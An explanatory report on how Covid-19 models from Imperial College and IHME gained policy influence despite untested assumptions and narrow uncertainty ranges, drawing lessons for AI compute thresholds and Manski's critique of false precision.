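# Why Polished but Weak Quantitative Models Gain Policy Influence, and What This Means for AI Risk Modeling

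## Models, forecasts and thresholds in government decisions

Governments have to make decisions that depend on things nobody can yet observe, such as next year's tax receipts or the number of hospital beds an epidemic will fill. For many of these decisions, they use the output of quantitative models, which this report calls policy models. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's manual for checking such work in the British civil service, describes a model as a tool for studying part of the real world, usually by combining data with theory and assumptions to produce numerical estimates.

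Some models greatly influence policy even though their assumptions are untested or their stated uncertainty is too narrow. The best-known disputed cases date from the spring of 2020, when officials on both sides of the Atlantic used figures for Covid-19 deaths published by research groups in London and Seattle. Similar questions now arise over AI. Governments hear risk estimates that nobody can yet compare with outcomes, and some have written computing-power thresholds into law.

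The word "model" can also mean an AI model, which is a trained AI system such as a large language model. An analyst may use an AI system to produce estimates for a ministry, so the two meanings can overlap. *The AQuA Book* has separate guidance for such "black box" tools, whose inner workings the user cannot readily see. In AI regulation, though, officials normally want to control the AI model, and the policy model is the reasoning that connects some measurable fact about it to possible harm.

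### Forecasts and scenarios

The *Overview*, a primer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses a phone's mapping app as an everyday example of a model, in this case of roads and traffic. An arrival time of 6:10 displayed by the app is a forecast, a statement of what is expected to happen. If the driver asks how long the trip would take after the evening rush, the answer is a scenario (also called a conditional projection), a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. A driver who leaves at once and arrives at 6:40 learns that the forecast was wrong, but very little about how long the later trip would take.

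Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led Imperial College London's Covid-19 work, made the same distinction for the UK's public inquiry. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he wrote that forecasts answer "what will" questions and scenarios answer "what if" questions. Epidemic forecasts typically reach only a few weeks ahead, because people and governments change their behavior. Scenarios can cover months, but the policies governments adopt rarely match those the modelers assumed.

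The CDC still works this way. Its *Scenario Modeling Methods* describes modeling the 2025–26 respiratory season under two scenarios, at most one of which could come true. One had no important new Covid-19 variant, and the other had a variant that partly escaped immunity and arrived around the start of November.

The distinction between forecasts and scenarios affects who deserves blame for a bad number. Anyone can check a forecast against events, but once the government has acted, no one can check a scenario in which it did nothing. The UK government's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) called comparisons between such scenarios and actual events misleading. Critics can still examine a scenario's assumptions, such as how many infected people die or how far people would avoid each other without being told to. Officials themselves added to the confusion. The UK government's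 *Chapter 5*, a retrospective account of pandemic modeling, conceded that early requests to modelers had focused on "predicting the future".

### The advisers

Five bodies recur in the Covid-19 story:

- SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, gives the British government scientific advice in a crisis.
- SPI-M is the UK's expert group on epidemic modeling. It worked as SAGE's operational subgroup, under the name SPI-M-O, from January 2020 to March 2022. Under the current terms of reference of SPI-M (2026), it neither makes decisions nor judges value for money.
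- The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team grew out of an infectious-disease research center that Ferguson directs. Ferguson also sat on SAGE and SPI-M-O.
- IHME, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, is an independent research organization at the University of Washington School of Medicine, with Christopher Murray as its director.
- The President's Coronavirus Task Force, which the White House announced on 29 January 2020, led the US government's response. Deborah Birx was its response coordinator.

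Ferguson objects to the phrase "the Imperial model" because the team built seven transmission models for different purposes. People who use the phrase usually mean CovidSim, the simulation behind the team's Report 9 of March 2020.

### Simulating an epidemic, or fitting a curve

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. It equals the number of contacts a person has per day, multiplied by the chance that each contact passes on the infection and by the number of days the person stays infectious. With ten contacts a day, a 5% chance per contact and five infectious days, R0 is 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5. As immunity spreads or people cut their contacts, the average falls, and epidemiologists call the current value R. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. To bring R down to 1, a government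 has to block a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R0, which is half when R0 is 2 and three quarters when it is 4.

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. It is hard to measure early on because many infections are never recorded, and if most of those are mild, a rate calculated from recorded cases alone is too high. The rate also strongly affects the projected number of deaths. If 80% of a country of ten million people catch a virus that kills 1% of those infected, 80,000 die; at 0.5%, 40,000 die. Fast spread can still outweigh lower severity. When Omicron infections were doubling about every two days in December 2021, the UK government pointed out that halving the variant's severity would delay the same rise in hospital admissions by only two days.

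A transmission simulation puts these quantities to work. In its simplest form, modelers divide the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and calculate

new infections per day = b × I × S / N

where I is the number of infectious people, S the number still susceptible, N the whole population, and b the contacts per day multiplied by the chance of infection per contact. In the example above b is 0.5, so 1,000 infectious people in a wholly susceptible population cause 500 new infections a day. Modelers can lower b to represent a lockdown and see what follows. CovidSim belongs to a more elaborate family, in which the computer tracks each simulated person through households, schools and workplaces.

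IHME began from the other end. Its researchers reasoned that where tests are scarce, death counts are more reliable than case counts, so they fitted a curve to deaths. In the first version, cumulative deaths per head followed an S-shaped formula:

D(t) = (p / 2) × [1 + erf(a × (t − m))]

Here erf is a standard function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, p sets the final death toll, m sets the day when daily deaths peak, and a sets how steeply the curve climbs. The researchers adjusted the curve for the timing of social distancing, relying heavily on what had happened in Wuhan. The formula does not model transmission between people. In general, Ferguson thinks statistical models without a transmission process are poorly suited to predicting an epidemic's medium-term or long-term course, or the effect of interventions on it.

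### Two kinds of doubt, and a test

Policy models are subject to parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values fed into them, and structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether their equations describe the right process. *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* (Zelner, Riou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with the first weeks of the outbreak in Wuhan. An analyst estimating R0 from case counts also needs the date and size of the original outbreak and the time between generations of infections, because several combinations of these would produce the same counts. This is parameter uncertainty, and the analyst can carry a range of plausible values through to a range for R0. Structural uncertainty arose because some analysts also took the reported cases at face value, which works only if the authorities were detecting a constant share of infections. If that share was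 changing, the true R0 could lie well outside the stated range.

The ranges modelers report with their results usually reflect doubt about a model's numbers far better than doubt about its form. Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, explain why this can favor crude models. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and a simple curve has three. The same data determine two numbers more precisely than three, so, for an equally good fit, the straight line tends to have the narrower range, even if the true relationship is not linear. IHME's original curve, for example, has a single peak whatever values p, m and a take, so no range built on it can include a second wave.

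Official explanations have been inconsistent about how much uncertainty a model's interval covers. The UK government's *Introduction to epidemiological modelling, October 2021* (2021) correctly warned that outcomes may fall outside the stated interval. Two months later, the government's list of frequently asked questions said the interval around each scenario "captures any and all uncertainty", which no interval calculated from a single set of equations can do.

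One way to check a model's stated uncertainty is to measure its coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the stated range. A good 95% range should contain the true value about 95% of the time, and *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* applies this standard to its own forecasts. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, whose organizers fixed the evaluation method in advance, most of the contributed models were overconfident. One entry's 95% ranges for weekly German cases contained the actual figure seven times out of ten at one week ahead, and three times out of nine at two weeks. Nine or ten forecasts are too few to judge a single entry, but a fault shared by most entries is less likely to be due to chance.

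Measuring coverage requires a series of forecasts and their outcomes. Weekly case-count forecasting provides these, but scenarios whose conditions never came about and stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe that has not happened do not.

### The model inside a compute threshold

The computation used to train an AI model is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A compute threshold is the number of training FLOP above which the law places extra duties on an AI model or its developer. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

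A compute threshold is a rule based on an implicit policy model, in which more training computation makes an AI model more capable and greater capability makes it more dangerous. Compute serves as a measurable proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is an even less direct one. It therefore rejects compute thresholds as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

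The case for using compute thresholds anyway is largely practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that regulators can measure it early in an AI model's life, and that outsiders can verify it. They propose using compute to select AI models for closer scrutiny, and basing the precautions required of developers on other evidence. Wrongly flagging an AI model then does less harm, because it leads to an unnecessary examination and not a ban. Missing a dangerous AI model below the threshold is a more serious error, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine it.

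In epidemiology, the threshold R = 1 follows from the definition of R, because above it each infection causes more than one new infection on average, but nothing comparable singles out 10^25 FLOP. The 10^25 figure also has no stated error range, so there is no interval to check for coverage.

### Weakness, polish and influence

A policy model is weak if its output rests on untested assumptions, or if its stated uncertainty is narrower than its errors. People often disagree about whether a particular model is weak. Thorén and Gerlee write that the Imperial and IHME models both "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths. Defenders can answer that Imperial's no-action scenario, at least, assumed conditions that never occurred. The label also applies to a particular calculation, not to the people who made it. Zelner and colleagues, who are strict about uncertainty, called some of the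 Imperial group's work on the effects of different policies "reasonable".

Polish means features of presentation that signal quality without adding accuracy, such as precise figures, clean charts and complex code. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* observes that policymakers and journalists generally prefer a single best guess to a range, and the UK government admits that policymakers often take comfort from a line on a graph. However, Ferguson argues that detailed simulations are better suited to measures such as home isolation, which simpler models mostly have to treat as a general cut in contacts, but accepts that the simpler version is often better where data are missing. Complex code is therefore polish only when no evidence supports the detail, and officials can rarely tell this from the finished chart.

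There are four competing explanations for why policy models of disputed quality gain influence. The presentation account is that polish persuades officials who cannot judge the underlying model. The prestige account is that models gain influence through their builders' reputations and seats on the right committees. The timing account is that a model gains influence when its results are available just as officials need a number, or need backing for a choice they have nearly made. The merit account, the simplest of the four, is that officials used these models because, though rough, they were the best guide available.

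The accounts differ on whether the policy model was weak. The merit account requires that it was at least good enough for the decision, while the presentation account explains little if the content would have persuaded a careful reader anyway. Prestige and timing could make a good policy model influential as easily as a bad one.

They also differ on whether the policy model changed the decision. IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model* (2020) reproduces Birx's account, in which the task force reviewed 12 models, built its own estimate from reported cases, and only then found that Murray's group had "ended up at the same numbers". If she is right, IHME's figures confirmed the decision to extend social distancing through April 2020 but did not cause it. As an official defending the decision, though, she had an interest in making it sound well supported. In Britain, governments had an alarming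 number for weeks without acting urgently. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* called February 2020 "a lost month", although it found that all four governments knew of a worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of people would be infected.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a check would have helped. *The AQuA Book* distinguishes verification, which establishes that an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it suits its purpose. According to Ferguson, independent review of epidemic code is uncommon, and SPI-M-O relied mainly on comparing the results of separate groups. That comparison was more limited in early 2020 than it later became, because smaller groups could not start work as quickly as large ones. A check that exposed the untested assumptions before officials saw the chart should have reduced its influence if presentation was decisive,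 but officials who needed a number might have used it anyway if timing was decisive. Delay is also harmful, because infections that double every two days, as Omicron's did, increase about elevenfold during a week-long review.

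## How sound were the two most influential Covid-19 models?

On 16 March 2020, the Imperial team estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 2.2 million people in the United States. Later that month, IHME projected 81,114 American deaths over the following four months. Imperial's figure is 27 times as large, but the two do not contradict each other, because Imperial assumed that nobody did anything about the virus, while IHME assumed that every state would soon close schools and businesses and keep them closed. Comparing either figure with the eventual death count is not enough to judge it. It also matters how the modelers got from assumptions to results and how much uncertainty they acknowledged.

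### How Imperial built its scenarios

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) adapted a simulation that Ferguson and others had developed years earlier to plan for pandemic influenza. The model places simulated individuals on a map according to real population densities. Census data set their ages and household sizes, and other statistics set the sizes of school classes and workplaces and the distances people commute. An infectious person can pass on the virus at home, at school, at work or in a random encounter nearby. The team tuned these contacts so that about a third of transmission took place in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

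The team kept some of the influenza assumptions. It set contacts per person in schools at double the rate elsewhere because this reproduced the share of children who caught influenza in past pandemics. It also assumed that children passed on the new virus as readily as adults, though nobody yet knew whether they did. Most of the figures for the disease itself came from China. The team based its R0 of 2.4 on the early growth of the Wuhan outbreak and assumed an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. Its fatality rates, also from Chinese cases, ranged from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people aged 80 and over. Adjusted to the ages of the British population, they gave an overall infection fatality rate of 0.9%. The team assumed that half of critical-care patients would die, based on the opinion of clinicians.

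The team modeled government measures by changing the contact rates of the simulated people. It had to assume how much each measure would reduce contacts and, for three of them, how many people would comply.

| Measure | Assumed compliance | Assumed effect on contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days | 70% | Contacts outside the household fall by 75% |
| Their whole household stays at home for 14 days | 50% | Community contacts fall by 75%; contacts within the household double |
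| Over-70s keep their distance | 75% | Workplace contacts fall by 50% and other outside contacts by 75%; household contacts rise by 25% |
| Everyone keeps their distance | No separate figure | Community contacts fall by 75% and workplace contacts by 25%; household contacts rise by 25% |
| Schools and most universities close | No separate figure | Student families' household contacts rise by 50%; community contacts rise by 25% |

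Ferguson and colleagues called these values plausible and mostly pessimistic. Nobody could test them in March 2020, because no British or American government had tried such measures on this scale in living memory.

The team then compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, so that immunity builds up in the population. Suppression pushes R below 1 and holds it there until a vaccine arrives, which the team thought could take 18 months or more. With no measures at all, the simulation produced about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The best mitigation package, which combined home isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the over-70s for a few months, halved deaths to about 250,000. It also cut peak demand for critical-care beds by two thirds, but the peak was still eight times the National Health Service's emergency capacity.

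Suppression did far better in the simulation. With an R0 of 2.4 and all the measures except the separate one for the over-70s, the model projected between 8,700 and 39,000 British deaths over two years, depending on how early the government reacted to rising admissions. This required general distancing for roughly three quarters of that time. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, but warned that it might not succeed in the long run. They left its economic and ethical implications to others.

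### The headline figure by hand

Anyone with a calculator can get very close to 510,000. Let z be the share of the population that catches the virus by the end of an uncontrolled epidemic, and suppose that everyone mixes at random. Each infected person makes, on average, R0 contacts that would infect a susceptible person. In a population of N, the z × N people who catch the virus therefore make R0 × z × N such contacts between them, which is R0 × z for each member of the population. If the contacts fall at random, the chance that a particular person receives none of them is exp(−R0 × z). The people who receive none are the people who escape infection, and their share is 1 − z. This gives the final-size equation:

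z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the usual way to solve it is to guess a value, calculate the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. With R0 at 2.4, a first guess of 0.9 gives 0.885, then 0.880, then 0.879, and the result settles at about 0.88. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so 57.2 million would catch the virus. If 0.9% of them died, there would be about 515,000 deaths.

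The match is slightly closer than it should be. In the simulation, 81% of people caught the virus, not 88%, presumably in part because simulated people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues instead of mixing at random. Using 81% in the same calculation gives about 474,000 deaths. Still, the detail about households, schools and commuting changed the number of infections by only about 8%.

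Two inputs, R0 and the infection fatality rate, almost entirely determine the projected deaths, and the fatality rate matters more. When Ferguson and colleagues varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6, projected deaths without any measures rose from 410,000 to 550,000. Deaths are proportional to the fatality rate, so at 0.5% the hand calculation gives about 286,000. The team's 95% interval for the rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, which would scale the headline figure of 510,000 to between about 230,000 and 790,000. Yet Report 9 gave that figure as a single approximate number with no range, although it warned in general terms of very large uncertainties.

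A third assumption is that people carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands die around them, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely.

The advice to governments was more reliable than the projected death toll. If the virus had been half as severe as Ferguson and colleagues believed, the best mitigation package would still have required about four times the available critical-care beds. They also found that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed when they varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 and the fatality rate from 0.25% to 1.0%. They did not test fatality rates up to 1.4%, the top of their own interval, but a deadlier virus would have strengthened the case against mitigation.

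### The case against Report 9

Some academic critics thought the Imperial model was nearly useless for policy and that its faults were visible at the time. They objected that the team had taken R0 from the first few hundred cases in Wuhan and applied it to Britain. The two places differ in climate, habits and household structure, and European data were available by mid-March.

Later evidence weakens this objection, at least as a reason for thinking the model alarmist. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) found that an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5 best matched the deaths that followed in Britain. A better local estimate would therefore have made Report 9 gloomier. The difference matters most for how fast infections grow. If infections multiply by R0 every 6.5 days, they grow almost sevenfold in a fortnight with an R0 of 2.4 and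 about fifteenfold with an R0 of 3.5. The team's error gave ministers the impression that they had more time than they did.

The same critics argued that the way epidemiologists estimate R biases it upward. The estimates come from people who have already caught the virus, who tend to have more contacts than average. Applying their rate of spread to everyone exaggerates the epidemic's final size, because the most exposed people catch the virus first and those who remain are less exposed. The argument is right in principle, but the simulation allowed for some of these differences through age, household, school and workplace, which may be why it arrived at 81% and not 88%. Nobody can check how much lower the figure should have been, because no large country let the epidemic run without any change in behavior.

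Their most damaging complaint was that the team had barely tested the model's inputs. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the spread of a model's output, and Report 9 did this for only a few inputs, over narrow ranges. Other researchers later analyzed the released code much more fully. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, but many of them, such as those for vaccination, play no part in the Covid-19 scenarios. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers picked 60 to test and narrowed these to the 19 that made a noticeable difference. They then ran the code 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, drawing the 19 values from plausible ranges.

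Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and about two thirds in the other. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), how far social distancing reduces contacts in the community, and how long people with symptoms take to isolate themselves. The last two describe human behavior, about which the team had little evidence in March 2020.

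The researchers also compared the relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of the inputs and outputs. It averaged about 0.2 for the inputs. For deaths it was 0.61 in the scenario with the stricter trigger and 0.39 in the other, so the code magnified the uncertainty in its inputs about threefold and twofold, respectively. Report 9 had estimated 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and their highest plausible results were five or six times Report 9's figure.

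Even these wider ranges were mostly too low to include Britain's actual death count, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too late. The researchers had held R0 and the trigger for government action fixed within each scenario, so their ranges left out two of the largest sources of uncertainty. They noted that the Imperial team had never claimed to match the deaths of the coming months. Report 9 had also shown some of this uncertainty, with projected deaths under the package with all the measures ranging from 5,600 to 48,000 depending on R0 and the trigger.

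These findings concern the suppression scenarios, not the figure of 510,000, which does not depend on distancing. They show that Report 9 was least reliable in estimating deaths under the policy it recommended.

### Rerunning the code

Much of the public argument was about the software. Imperial did not release the code that had produced Report 9. Its team rebuilt the code as CovidSim with Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative, and published that version instead. It was therefore unclear whether CovidSim would reproduce the report's results.

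CODECHECK (2020), a service that reruns the programs behind scientific papers, issued a certificate for Report 9 on 29 May 2020. According to the University of Cambridge, the summary files its researcher Stephen Eglen produced were identical to those Ferguson supplied from the rebuilt code, and most differences from the figures in Report 9 were under 5%. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so his check was closer to what *The AQuA Book* calls verification than to validation. The researchers who carried out the sensitivity analysis also had access to the original code. They reproduced its results exactly on one cloud-computing platform but not on a different kind of machine.

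Rice and colleagues averaged ten runs of CovidSim for each of the mitigation scenarios in Report 9 and obtained essentially the same tables. Changing only the random numbers altered total deaths by about 5% and the date of the peak by about five days, so chance mattered much less than the fatality rate. They also found that the simulation could match recorded deaths well if R0 was higher than Report 9 had allowed and the epidemic had begun earlier. They did not regard the original values as a failure of the model, since better ones were not available in early March.

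However, a good fit after the event is weak evidence. Rice and colleagues acknowledged that changing other inputs could have fitted the same deaths. Their best fit also implied that about 10% of people had caught the virus in the first wave, whereas antibody surveys at the time suggested about 5%. They cited deaths in care homes and signs that antibody tests were missing some past infections as possible reasons for the gap.

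The replication drew attention to a result that appeared in a table in Report 9 but not in its summary. Adding school and university closures to the best mitigation package increased total deaths in the model. The package cut deaths by about half on its own but by only about 30% with closures added. Closures suppress the first wave so well that most people are still susceptible when the measures end. A second wave then reaches older people just as the advice for them to keep their distance expires. The result holds only if no vaccine arrives and the measures end on schedule. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects expert comment for journalists, feared that people would take the result out of context and apply it to the outbreaks then under way in universities.

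The reruns showed that the software worked but that its answers depended on a handful of uncertain inputs. That problem was harder to act on than a flaw in the code, which programmers could have fixed.

### IHME's curve and its debt to Wuhan

IHME's first model was far simpler, with an S-shaped formula that has only three adjustable numbers. On day m, when daily deaths peak, the formula puts cumulative deaths at exactly p / 2, half the final toll, and daily deaths then fall as fast as they rose.

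Early in an epidemic, death counts alone are not enough to estimate these numbers. The curve starts out much the same whether the final toll will be 10,000 or 100,000, so IHME had to use data from places that were further along. At the end of March, only Wuhan had completed a wave.

IHME linked each American state to Wuhan through the timing of social distancing. It started a count when a state's deaths passed 0.31 per million people. Each day without any distancing measures added 1 to the count, each day with one measure added 0.67 and each day with two added 0.334. The count stopped once three of four measures (school closures, business closures, stay-at-home advice and travel restrictions) were in force. A state that spent four days with no measures, three days with one and two days with two would have a count of about 6.7. The larger the count, the later or higher the state's peak, and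 IHME estimated the strength of this relationship mainly from Wuhan. It called the equivalence between one, two and three measures arbitrary and acknowledged that Americans might not comply as people in Wuhan had.

IHME assumed that states that had not yet acted would do so within a week and keep the measures in place throughout the epidemic. On that basis, it projected 81,114 deaths in four months, with a 95% range from 38,242 to 162,106. Daily deaths would peak at over 2,300 in the second week of April and drop below ten in the first days of June.

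At Imperial's fatality rate of 0.9%, 81,114 deaths would mean about 9 million infections, or under 3% of Americans. More than nine in ten would still have been susceptible in June, yet the curve's single peak ruled out a second wave.

IHME had respectable reasons for building the model this way. Tests were scarce, and IHME believed that standard transmission models exaggerated the danger by ignoring how people and governments respond. Wuhan had stopped its outbreak long before most residents caught the virus. The model's first users were hospitals at the University of Washington, which needed to know how many beds to prepare over the next few weeks. Their region had adopted distancing early, so the assumption suited them better than it suited the country.

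### Four projections in six weeks

IHME revised its figures often. The following are its projections of total US deaths.

| Projection | Central figure | Range | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 | Late July |
| Mid-April data | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 | End of July |
| 29 April | about 72,400 | 59,300–114,200 | 4 August |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 | 4 August |

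IHME's team improved several parts of the method for the April version, described in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). They now drew on data from 13 places where deaths had peaked, including parts of Italy and Spain, and used mobile-phone data to estimate how much each distancing measure reduced movement. For states with enough data, they also blended 13 copies of the bell-shaped curve of daily deaths, spaced two days apart. The blend could represent a longer or lopsided peak, but because the copies spanned only 24 days, it still could not represent a plateau lasting months or a second wave.

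Actual deaths soon exceeded the central projections. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* records that the count passed the April projection of about 60,000 before the end of that month and was above 125,000 by 1 July. When IHME replaced its 29 April projection on 4 May, GeekWire reported that the count already exceeded 68,000, so the old projection allowed for only about 4,400 more deaths over three months. IHME estimated that almost that many Americans had been dying every 30 hours at the mid-April peak.

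IHME's ranges are more revealing than its central figures. On 1 July the death count was still inside the wide range from March but above the top of the narrower range from 29 April, with five weeks of the forecast period left. The extra data had narrowed the range without correcting the shape of the curve, an example of structural uncertainty, so the forecast became more confident and less accurate. The World Economic Forum (2020) printed the 29 April and 4 May ranges together, and the 4 May central figure is well above the top of the 29 April range.

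IHME attributed the increase to rising mobility and to the easing of distancing that it expected in 31 states by 11 May. That can explain only part of the increase, because IHME changed its method on the same day. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, it used pure curve-fitting only until 29 April and then moved to a hybrid that included a simulation of transmission. By late May it had replaced the hybrid too. The published figures do not separate the effect of the new method from that of the new assumptions about behavior.

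Some of IHME's hospital estimates had implausibly narrow ranges. For peak hospital demand in the European Economic Area, the April paper gave 120,080 beds, with a 95% range of 119,183 to 121,107, less than 1% either side. The number of deaths was fairly well known because the peak there had already passed. But to convert deaths into beds, IHME used fixed typical lengths of stay and, for countries without their own data, a ratio of admissions to deaths pooled from elsewhere, and nobody knew those quantities to within 1%.

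### Testing the ranges

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as we go*, checked how often the actual number of daily deaths in each state fell within IHME's 95% ranges. Even for predictions made one day ahead, the actual number was outside the range up to 70% of the time, when it should have been outside about 5% of the time. In later versions, the ranges contained the actual number more often, but Marchant and colleagues thought this could be because IHME had widened them. The central predictions did not improve.

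Some of these misses probably occurred because states often report deaths late or in batches, which a range drawn around a smooth curve doesn't account for. But hospitals and officials had to work with the reported numbers, and a range that omits an obvious source of error is too narrow.

In mid-April, *Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) had given reasons to expect such failures. One of the three worked at Imperial College, though their objections do not depend on Imperial's results. Like Ferguson, they distrusted longer-range projections from a model that does not represent transmission. IHME's model also treated distancing as equally effective everywhere, although China had imposed much stricter rules and had done so after only 17 deaths. The death counts were also doubtful. In Bergamo, in northern Italy, excess deaths were several times the official Covid-19 toll. IHME's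 ranges were already wide, and would have been wider if they had accounted for these problems.

Jewell and colleagues also objected that the projections were unstable. IHME's projected death toll for New York State rose from 10,243 on 27 March to 15,546 three days later. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson cancer research center in Seattle, similarly took the constant changes as a sign that the model was unreliable for prediction. This argument is weaker than the one about coverage. Forecasters should revise their figures when new data arrive, and the second New York figure was well inside the first range of 5,167 to 26,444. The jump on 4 May was different because it went beyond the range IHME had published days before.

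Finally, they pointed out that people were treating the top of IHME's range as the worst case, when it was only the upper end of a scenario in which distancing worked and under 5% of the population caught the virus. They recommended that IHME's charts show only the band of uncertainty, because the central line made the model look more precise than it was.

### Forecast or scenario

The main defense of IHME, the philosopher Schroeder's *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021), argued that critics had mistaken a conditional projection for a forecast. Schroeder disclosed that he had been a visiting fellow at IHME in 2010 and had published with its director, Murray. In early April, IHME's website carried the heading "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Much of the United States never adopted such measures, so in Schroeder's view the actual toll cannot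 show that the projection was wrong.

On this reading, the model projected that about 60,000 people would die even if the whole country did everything it could, which was much worse than the public understood. By the end of May about 107,000 had died, so if the projection was right, about 47,000 of those deaths resulted from doing less. Schroeder thought 60,000 was a reasonable figure for a strict response. Germany, with about a quarter of the American population, had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave, equivalent to roughly 36,000 in the United States.

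Schroeder conceded that IHME had encouraged the confusion. It referred to forecasting on its explanatory pages, and Murray answered critics by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." IHME went further in the April paper, writing that hospital planners needed forecasts of "the most likely trajectory" and offering its results to meet that need. A hospital manager ordering ventilators needs to know how many patients will arrive, so a scenario that the region is not following is no help.

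The defense also does not apply to the coverage test. Imperial assumed that people took about five days to develop symptoms and another five to reach hospital, and IHME put the average time from hospital to death at eight days. People who died had therefore typically caught the virus about 18 days earlier. Relaxing a state's rules could not affect the next day's deaths, so governors who did not follow the scenario cannot be blamed for a failed one-day prediction. Schroeder limited his argument to the early April version and did not try to defend the model's ranges.

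### How far the criticism is agreed

The case against IHME's first model is the stronger of the two. Its weakness was structural, because the published ranges assumed that the shape of the curve was right. Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, a review of IHME's first paper, found that the approach could not capture slow declines or resurgences. IHME in effect accepted this when it abandoned pure curve-fitting after about five weeks. The remaining dispute is about what the early death toll meant, and Schroeder's reading of it is defensible. Nobody can now establish whether strict distancing in every state until the end of May would have kept deaths to 60,000.

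Opinion is more divided on Imperial's model, partly because the results in Report 9 varied widely in quality. The estimate of 510,000 deaths follows from two inputs and an unrealistic premise, which Report 9 stated openly. The estimate is weak in one respect, because Report 9 gave no range for it even though the report's own interval for the fatality rate implied a very wide one. The finding that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals holds under large changes in the inputs, and Rice and colleagues thought the main conclusions "not especially surprising" for a virus that kills about 1% of those it infects. The death tolls under suppression rested on guesses about behavior, and the later sensitivity analysis showed how much the tolls could change with those guesses.

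Critics and defenders of Report 9 agree that the rebuilt code reproduces the published results, that the R0 of 2.4 was too low for Britain, and that the epidemic had started earlier than the team supposed. They disagree about whether a model with so many unmeasured inputs should have been used to compare policies at all. Critics argued that modelers who cannot establish their inputs should not base recommendations on them. Rice and colleagues judged the model by whether the team had used the best values available at the time, and by that standard it passed.

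## The case that presentation persuades

Anyone who read the Imperial and IHME papers closely in the spring of 2020 could have found most of their weak points, because the assumptions about compliance, fatality rates and Wuhan were in print. According to the presentation account, officials rarely read policy models that closely. They see a death toll, a date or a line on a chart, and these look like knowledge however good or bad the model behind them is. The economist Charles Manski and the historian Theodore Porter have each made a version of this argument, and researchers have since tested parts of it in experiments.

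### Exact numbers on weak assumptions

In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, Manski (2011) uses "incredible certitude" to mean making exact predictions from assumptions too weak to support them. He sorts the practice into six types. One is "conventional certitude", a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. Another is "wishful extrapolation", the use of untenable assumptions to carry a finding from one setting to another.

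Manski's (2018) main example of conventional certitude in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which tells the US Congress what each bill will cost. In 2010 the CBO estimated that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would together cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Both parties use such figures, and newspapers mostly report them as fact. Yet the result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond to new incentives. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote that an honest estimate of a tax change's effect on revenue could often be half or twice the published one. By that standard, the CBO could have honestly reported a deficit reduction anywhere from $69 billion to $276 billion.

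Analysts told Manski that they had little choice but to report a single number. A colleague said that clients need one and will not accept a range, and a former CBO director expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office admitted uncertainty in its official predictions. Manski considers three defenses of the practice. The first is that the public cannot cope with uncertainty, but he finds little evidence for this, since people differ widely in how they handle it. The second is that a single number simplifies a decision, which is true, but the decision may be worse if the number is wrong. The third is that a shared number helps people coordinate, as when both parties in Congress argue from the same estimate. He concludes that these defenses justify false precision in a few limited contexts at most.

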